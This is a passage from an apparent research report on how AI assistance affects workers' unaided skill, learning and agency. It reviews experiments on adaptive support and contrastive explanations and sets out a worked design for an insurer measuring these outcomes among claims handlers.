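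The records also showed that people low in need for cognition clicked the button for optional help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in the trait. Many of them therefore got almost no help. The chess players who could reveal the best move had the opposite problem, as they asked for more and more help over 12 weeks. Asking for help gave people in the exercise task more to read, but it saved the chess players from having to find the move.

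### How the policies performed

Buçinca and colleagues then tested the policies on new people in two experiments. The standard design in the table gives a recommendation and an explanation on every question.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 316 | 964 |
| Assisted questions | 21 | 15 |
| Unaided questions afterwards | 6 | 9 |
| Accuracy with AI | Accuracy policy beat the standard design, whatever people's need for cognition | Accuracy policy beat the standard design, explanations alone and randomly chosen support, whatever people's need for cognition |
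| Later unaided accuracy | Learning policy beat the accuracy policy, but only among people low in need for cognition | No significant difference between the policies overall |

The accuracy policy worked well in both tests. In the first, people high in need for cognition got 75% right with it, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition got 77% right with it, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

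However, the accuracy policy used information that no real assistant has, namely whether each AI suggestion was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and chose it to keep the experiment simple. Because there were only two possible answers, software with this information could simply give the right one. A real system would have to rely on estimates of its own uncertainty, so the gain would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

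The learning policy did not significantly improve learning over the standard design in either test. Buçinca and colleagues count their hypothesis as supported because they predicted only that the policy would do as well or better. But the margins of error were wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. The researchers also found that a policy giving equal weight to both goals did about as well as the specialised policies. This is weak evidence about learning, since no policy clearly did better than the others on it.

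One planned comparison in the second test did favour explanations alone over the standard design. People low in need for cognition learned more with them, but they also followed the AI's errors more often. The AI's explanations for wrong answers were true but irrelevant, such as the benefits of a hard workout when someone wanted flexibility. People who thought about these explanations could therefore learn a fact and still draw the wrong conclusion.

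### Why learning was harder to improve

The software had much less data on learning than on accuracy. Each of the 142 people answered 24 assisted questions but only six unaided follow-up questions, which gave 3,408 results for accuracy and 852 for learning. The software had to spread these results over 256 combinations of state and support. It also had to credit each unaided answer to four earlier questions, although the data didn't show which of them had taught the person anything.

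The four available types of support also limited what any policy could achieve, since picking the best one hardly helps if none of them teaches people much. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their explanations were part of the problem. The explanations taught facts about exercise, such as that pilates improves flexibility, while many questions required people to balance a person's goals against their preferences.

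The second test also gave people less opportunity to learn. To measure learning more reliably, Buçinca and colleagues added unaided questions and cut the assisted ones from 21 to 15 to make room. Half of the people in that test finished the whole study in about 14 minutes.

### Explaining the likely mistake

If the explanations were the problem, better ones might help people whatever kind of support they receive. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on the same exercise task. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice, while a contrastive one explains why that choice is better than the one the person would probably have made.

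The researchers trained a simple model on laypeople's unaided answers to predict what people would choose. Another model, trained on an expert's answers, scored each exercise for how well it fitted the person's goals, fitness and preferences. The software compared the scores for the AI's choice and the predicted human choice, kept only the points where they differed, and had GPT-4 turn these into a sentence or two. For example, someone who wants to lose weight might read why running would help them more than pilates.

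In the experiment, 628 participants chose from seven exercises. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the designs, then five more alone.

| Design | Correct on the last five questions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, after deciding first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% |

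The figures adjust for how well people did at the start. The eight-point advantage of the predicted contrast over an ordinary explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and people were about as accurate with either explanation while they had the AI. This is better evidence of learning than the 2024 policies produced, and it came from changing what the explanation covered, without making anyone wait or decide first. But the advantage was less than half a question out of five, measured minutes after the practice, and the researchers did not test whether it lasted.

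The comparison with no AI is less reliable. The researchers removed participants who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only if they had the AI. The group without AI may therefore have kept more people who were not trying. This doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation.

The contrastive explanations also did not make people more sceptical. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 59% when they had decided first, although deciding first had reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a criticism of someone's own answer is so persuasive that it cancels the benefit of deciding first. Miller similarly objects that contrastive explanations give reasons only for the AI's choice. An assistant that gave the evidence on both sides might avoid this, but the experiment did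 not include one.

People who saw the predicted contrast reported more freedom of choice than those who saw an ordinary explanation, yet they accepted the AI's errors just as often. The design made people feel more agency, but there was no sign that they had more influence over those decisions. How competent they felt was also unrelated to how much they had learned.

### Learning modes and hints

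Commercial chatbots now offer some of these designs as learning modes, which guide students through a problem instead of answering at once. Older research on teaching supports the approach. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their own reasoning moderately improved learning. It is hard to know how much help to withhold, because a hint that comes too early replaces the student's thinking and one that comes too late leaves them stuck. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) notes that educational researchers call this the "assistance dilemma".

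OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in 2025. It works through written instructions to the model, and OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* acknowledges that this can produce inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 300 college students. Some students prepared for exams with one of two versions of study mode, and the others used web search and YouTube without AI summaries. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience there was no clear difference, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

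The trial doesn't show that study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. Much of study mode's benefit could come simply from having a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found that undergraduates with access to standard AI tools scored 63.5% on a test straight after studying, compared with 56.3% for those without, a relative gain of 13%. That is similar to the gain in the trial, though the subjects and tests were different. The Turkish school experiment did compare an ordinary chatbot with a tutor that gave hints. The tutor avoided the ordinary chatbot's harm but taught pupils no more than their books did.

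Teachers can also build their own assistants. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found an average learning gain across assistants that worked in different ways. In 19 classes the assistant coached students without giving away the answer, and in 25 it mainly explained concepts and answered questions about the course. The result supports letting instructors adapt AI to their courses, but it doesn't show that withholding answers caused the gain.

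*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which school pupils on summer business courses worked through six tasks with AI teammates that never did the task for them. The teammates offered ideas, disagreed and sometimes proposed a flawed plan to see whether the pupil would object. Other pupils did the same tasks alone on worksheets and could use any AI tool. The pupils with AI teammates later received higher marks for their business plans.

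This suggests that an AI can give people something to argue with as well as something to copy. But the pupils also received detailed feedback after each task, which may have helped as much as the teammates did. Globerson and colleagues planned to test the pupils' skills before and after the course, but too few completed both tests, so the main result concerns the pupils' finished plans rather than their skills.

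### AI-free cases and staged access

An employer can make sure people keep practising, without changing the software, by requiring them to handle some cases without AI. The rule might cover one case in ten, one day a week, or the first look at every case. A few of the radiation oncology staff practised this way, as aviation authorities advise pilots to do.

Colonoscopy studies offer some indirect evidence on how much unaided work doctors need to keep their skills. The Polish and Japanese doctors all kept doing many procedures without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Neither study compared doctors required to do some cases without AI with doctors who always used it, so employers can't use them to decide how many AI-free cases to require. If the Polish fall was real, though, unaided detection can decline even when doctors do many cases without AI.

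If handlers can pick their own AI-free claims, they will probably pick easy ones, which teach them little. The employer can avoid this by choosing the claims at random. The employer can also reveal the AI's answer after the handler has decided, so that the handler can correct mistakes before they affect customers. This is harder in colonoscopy, because the doctor might have to inspect the bowel twice.

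Under staged access, trainees might start unaided, move on to hints or explanations, and see full recommendations only after passing a test. The experiment with patent lawyers fits this idea, since AI improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not, on average, that of juniors. But novices in the call centre apparently learned from suggestions they received almost from the start, and a strict waiting period might have prevented this.

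Advanced players in the chess trial overused the button as much as beginners did, so experience is not a good reason to remove all limits either. Stefanos Poulidis, one of the researchers, recommends in INSEAD Knowledge that organisations restrict AI help on problems that are hard for a person but within reach, and allow it freely elsewhere. He also suggests alerts that mark an important decision without saying what to do. The trial shows that adding the button did harm, but it can't show whether such alerts helped, because both groups of players received them. An employer following his main recommendation would also need to know which problems are within each person's reach.

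Trainees can also practise away from real cases. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a five-week trial in which trainee therapists practised with a simulation. After each session, the software randomly varied whether they received AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said. They rated the practice 1.3 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they received feedback and reflected on particular things than when they received no feedback and reflected on the whole session. They gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions, and their opinions of the practice don't measure how much they learned.

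### Slower work, lower ratings and who decides

The most obvious drawback is slower work. Suppose a claim takes five minutes with a recommendation and nine when the handler has to decide first. Using the slower design on every claim would increase handling time by 80%, while using it on one claim in ten would add only 8%.

Users sometimes dislike these designs. In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the standard ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but did not trust them significantly less. People who received a contrastive explanation only after deciding felt less competent and less free than those who saw it beforehand, and they learned no more. But in the two tests of the 2024 policies, people who learned more did not enjoy the task less. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that guides students towards more specific requests for help. Several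 students valued not being "spoonfed answers", although questionnaires showed no significant change in how well they managed their own learning.

People may also stop responding to the prompts, which De Jong compares to users dismissing security warnings without reading them. De Jong also raises the possibility, not yet tested, that people who reflect only when prompted by software may lose the habit of reflecting on their own. A tool meant to preserve judgement could then end up replacing part of it.

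When the feature is optional, the people who most need to try first may be the least likely to leave it on, as the low click rate among people low in need for cognition suggests. Trials should therefore count everyone who was offered the feature, whether or not they used it. OpenAI's study mode trial did this, so its result is more relevant to ordinary use than an average among keen users would be.

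Making the feature compulsory solves that problem but takes a decision away from the worker. It can also insult experienced doctors, who may reasonably object to being treated as if they had not thought about the case. Adapting the support to each person would avoid some needless delays, but the software would have to estimate how competent or thoughtful they are. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use this information to discriminate. They argue that the people who use the system should set its goals and decide what it records about them.

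Workers who set the goals might still give in to the quick answer later, as many of the chess players did. Letting people choose in advance is one way to respect both their goals and their wish for quick answers. A handler could decide on Monday to try a fifth of the week's claims before seeing the software's answers, and the software would then hide its answers on those claims with no override. The chess players who would rather have had no tips would probably accept such a limit. The limit would be a worker's own choice only if the employer also gave them time for the slower claims.

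## Tracking several human outcomes in a workplace

An ordinary employer could track all of these outcomes together. Suppose an insurer is about to give its 60 claims handlers an AI assistant that recommends whether to pay each claim. The insurer wants to know how the assistant affects the handlers' skill, growth, initiative, agency, enjoyment and collaboration over a year. Getting a useful answer would take a little over one working day per handler each quarter.

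### A year with 60 claims handlers

All 60 handlers take a baseline test in December, before anyone has the assistant. The insurer then randomly picks 30 to start using it in January, while the other 30 wait until July. Everyone takes the test again at the end of each quarter. In June, the insurer can compare the unaided scores of handlers who have used AI for six months with those of similar handlers who have never used it. The difference is the skilling effect. If the second group's scores also fall after July, the first group's decline is less likely to be a coincidence.

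Without the waiting group, the insurer might mistake an older trend for an effect of AI. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* that British employees' freedom to make decisions about their own tasks has declined since 2012, long before generative AI.

The test consists of closed claims, so mistakes don't affect customers. Each handler gets a new random selection from one large pool every quarter, which keeps the tests equally hard on average. Assessors from another office grade the decisions and the written reasons without knowing who wrote them, when, or whether that person uses AI. The pool includes claims that the AI gets wrong, to check whether handlers have learned to make the same mistakes.

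Between tests, the assistant hides its recommendation on a random one in 20 live claims until the handler has entered a decision. A handler who decides 50 claims a week would decide about 30 this way each quarter. Handlers may take less care over these decisions because they know the AI's recommendation is about to appear, so the insurer should report the results separately from the test's. The assistant can also run in the background on the waiting group's claims. Wang and Baiocchi point out that researchers can record what an AI would have recommended even when nobody sees it. The insurer can then count how often people make the same mistakes as the AI without having used it.

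| Outcome | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Accuracy on familiar kinds of claim, without AI | Baseline, then quarterly |
| Growth | Accuracy on a kind of claim new to the team, without AI | Baseline, then quarterly |
| Initiative | Time spent on the hardest test claims, and how many the handler skips | Baseline, then quarterly |
| Agency | Share of the AI's wrong suggestions that handlers correct, in a sample of live claims, and four survey questions | Quarterly |
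| Enjoyment | Two questions about the claim just finished | One random day a week |
| Collaboration | Tally of help given and received, with the subject | One week a quarter |

The insurer can take its four questions on agency from an official survey, so that it can compare its answers with national ones. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) measures influence by how often managers consult employees before setting objectives, and how often employees help improve work processes, influence decisions that matter to their work, and apply their own ideas.

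Collaboration is harder to compare between the groups because they work side by side. If AI users stop asking questions, colleagues in the waiting group have fewer to answer, so people in both groups may help each other less. The insurer should therefore also compare collaboration across the whole team with its baseline.

### How many test claims the insurer needs

Suppose unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of cases in each period is

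n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26] ÷ (0.80 − 0.74)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. The result is about 770 cases before the rollout and 770 after it, or 13 per handler each time. At ten minutes a claim, that is a test of about two hours.

But the formula assumes that every case is independent, which isn't true of 13 decisions by one handler. A good handler gets most of them right, so each extra case from the same person adds less information than a case from somebody new. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is how alike one person's results are. With ρ at 0.05, the multiplier for 13 cases is 1.6, which suggests 21 cases each. But raising m to 21 also raises the multiplier, so 21 cases are too few, and the requirement is met only at 34 cases each, or about 2,000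 in total. This is a cautious figure for a before-and-after comparison, because the same people take both tests and lasting differences between people largely cancel out.

Comparing the two groups of 30 needs more cases. If the insurer used only the June scores, no number of cases would be enough, because 30 people are too few to average out the differences between strong and weak handlers. If it instead compared each person's change since December, about 47 cases per person at each test, or roughly a day's work, would be enough, provided that the differences between handlers are stable and the AI affects everyone about equally.

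With only 13 cases per person, the smallest gap between the groups that the insurer could reliably detect would be about 11 or 12 points, so it could find "no significant difference" even if there were a serious loss. A firm that can't spare a day per quarter would do better to find partners, because four teams of 60, each with half its members starting first, would need only 12 cases per person.

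### When output and enjoyment rise but skill falls

Suppose the two groups scored the same in December and produce these results in June. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between handlers), so that the three differences are on the same scale.

| | Waiting group | AI group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided per week | 50 | 56 | +0.6 |
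| Enjoyment, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.0 | +0.4 |
| Unaided accuracy | 80% | 74% | −0.6 |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would call the assistant a success. If the insurer averaged all three with equal weights, the combined score would be +0.13, which also looks like a success. If unaided accuracy counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, the score would be −0.05. The sign depends on the weights, and neither score would show that the handlers have become worse at judging claims alone.

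The insurer should therefore show the results side by side, with their margins of error, before anyone combines them. The measured fall in accuracy was six points, but with 47 cases per person, the true fall could be anywhere from about two to ten points.

Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports a separate index for each of seven dimensions of job quality, including work intensity, social environment, and skills and discretion. Its *Trends in job quality* explains that the indices are separate because job quality is multidimensional. Measures within a single dimension can also move in opposite directions. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, based on 36,644 interviews in 35 countries, found that people's use of their skills and access to training had improved, while their ability to influence collective work processes and apply their own ideas had declined.

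The insurer sometimes needs a single score, for instance to choose between two assistants. Managers should not set the weights for that score alone, since they gain from the extra output while the handlers bear much of the loss of skill. Handlers should have at least an equal say, and somebody should represent the customers whose claims depend on unaided judgement when the assistant fails. Everyone involved should agree on the weights before the first results arrive, because afterwards each side will know which weights favour it.

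They could also set a minimum for each outcome, such as a limit on how far unaided accuracy may fall, regardless of output. The results in the table might breach that limit, but that would not be a reason to withdraw the assistant. The insurer could first hide the AI's view on one claim in five instead of one in 20, and see whether accuracy recovers by December.

### Gaming, surveillance and missing answers

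People will try to influence these measures if their pay depends on the results. A manager whose bonus depends on high unaided scores could coach handlers on the test claims, and handlers who had to show independence could overrule the AI at random. The insurer should keep the results out of pay and appraisals and add new claims to the test pool each quarter.

In the Boston Consulting Group article *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) report that managers at CNIL, the French data protection authority, assess how well employees challenge AI output. They write that this has helped to sustain critical thinking, but they give no measurements. The assessment may also teach employees to disagree with AI where a manager can see it. They also report that when Salesforce introduced new evaluation methods alongside new technology, employees became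 anxious and their performance was distorted.

Workers may have their own reasons to influence what gets recorded. In the hospital study by Ehsan and colleagues, a dosimetrist said that documenting each rejected AI suggestion was "building a case file for my own necessity". This motive is understandable, but it makes a count of rejections weaker evidence of good judgement, so blind assessors should check a sample of the rejections.

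Close monitoring could also reduce the agency that the insurer is trying to measure. The European Commission (2025) notes that technologies for monitoring and managing workers can increase stress and reduce autonomy. Ehsan and colleagues limited this risk by showing their log of who changed a treatment plan, and why, only to clinicians, not to management. They also let people mask their names and kept the data apart from performance metrics. The insurer could let handlers see their own results, give managers only group averages, and never collect what colleagues write to each other.

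Handlers will probably fear dismissal most, because a quarterly test identifies the weakest of them. Before the baseline, the insurer should sign an agreement with the staff or their union that nobody may use the scores in decisions about dismissal, promotion or redundancy. An outside researcher should hold the list that links names to scores and destroy it when the study ends. The insurer can still use its ordinary quality checks to find handlers who make dangerous mistakes.

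Survey results can improve because unhappy people stop answering. Suppose 18 of the 30 AI users answer in June and rate their enjoyment at 5.0 on average, while the 12 who don't answer would have averaged 4.2. The true average is then about 4.7, and the apparent gain of 0.4 over the waiting group's 4.6 shrinks to about 0.1. Keeping surveys short and giving people paid time to complete them helps raise the response rate. The insurer should publish that rate with every result and calculate how low the missing answers would have to be to cancel the gain.

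The vendor may update the assistant during the year, which would make the groups harder to compare. The insurer can ask the vendor to freeze the version until the June test. If an update can't wait, the insurer should record the date and run both versions on the same few hundred closed claims to see how many recommendations change. Scores on the AI-free test can still be compared after an update, but either version might have caused a fall in them.

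Finally, some handlers will leave, which can hide a loss of skill. Suppose the AI group averages 74% unaided and its five weakest members, who average 56%, resign. The remaining 25 average 77.6%, so more than half of the loss seems to disappear although nobody has improved. The insurer should compare each remaining handler with their own baseline and invite leavers to take a last test during their notice period. It should also report how many people left each group, because the assistant may itself have caused any difference.

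### Early-warning signals from radiation oncology

Test scores arrive only once a quarter. Ehsan and colleagues worked with hospital staff on earlier signals, such as approvals given almost instantly and decisions with no written reason from a colleague. For programmers, the equivalent is AI-written code merged without edits. Each signal triggers a response. One radiation oncologist treated three automatic approvals in a row as a reason to review a case without AI. The staff also proposed using some of the time the AI had saved to practice without it each month.

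These signals are easy to collect, because most software already records how long people take. But an instant approval may be sensible on an easy claim, and nobody has shown that people who approve quickly go on to lose skill. Ehsan and colleagues assessed the whole framework in two workshops, where seven hospital staff and ten software workers applied it to imagined scenarios and predicted that it would help. To test whether it does, the researchers recommend comparing teams that use it with teams that don't, and reviewing the results after three to six months. They would track the errors people make without AI, whether people's trust matches the AI's accuracy, and how much autonomy people report.

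The insurer could test the signals at no extra cost by checking whether handlers who made more instant approvals between January and March lost more unaided accuracy by June. If they did not, it could stop tracking instant approvals.

### Official surveys and executives' opinions

Governments now ask large samples of workers about AI, but mostly about whether they use it. In Eurofound's survey, 12% said they used "artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". The question was yes-or-no, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, reports that use in Britain rose from 15% to 24% in less than a year, with respondents deciding what counted as AI. The paper recommends a permanent observatory to track how AI affects employment and job quality.

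Eurofound's press release *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* associates generative AI with less monotonous work and with people assessing the quality of their own work more often. This does not show that AI improved anyone's job. Henseke found that, among employees in occupations where AI could do a lot, those with more influence at work were more likely to use it. If AI users have more agency than non-users, they could therefore have had it before they started using AI.

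Henseke also shows that comparing AI users with similar non-users can be misleading. Users were 13 percentage points more likely to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. But people whose jobs are already changing may be quicker to adopt AI. Henseke used differences between countries and occupations to separate this explanation from an effect of AI, and found no clear effect on either the removal or the creation of tasks.

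Canada has gone further in measuring agency. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that software set the pace of work for 24% of people who used AI or automation, compared with 16% of all workers. The figure varied by technology, at 42% among users of automated storage systems and 23% among users of generative AI. A newer questionnaire, Statistics Canada's *Labour Market Indicators* (2026), covers how often people use generative AI, for what share of their tasks, and why others don't use it. It has no questions on skill, enjoyment or agency, and one member of a household can answer for the rest. In the United States, the Foundation for American Innovation has proposed that a survey of about 60,000 households include three monthly questions on whether people use generative AI at work, how often, and what role their employer plays.

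None of these surveys tests what people can do without AI. The insurer can best use them as a benchmark for its own questions on influence and enjoyment.

Executives' opinions get more attention than they deserve as evidence of lost skill. Goel and colleagues surveyed 70 senior executives, and half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations. Only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. Executives can reliably say whether their company has a plan, but they mostly see finished work, so they are poorly placed to judge whether employees have lost skill. The researchers did not test anyone's skills. The survey also comes from Boston Consulting Group, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it advises companies on AI and on managing staff.

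A larger survey has the same problem. *The AI skills gap is really a 'critical thinking' gap* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports similar worries from a survey of 1,540 board members and executives, but these are also opinions about other people's abilities. David Martin, one of the consultants behind the smaller survey, advises people to work without AI for one week every quarter to prove that they still can (*Is AI deskilling you?*, The News International, 2026). Grading that week's work blind and comparing it with work from before AI was introduced would give better evidence than either survey.
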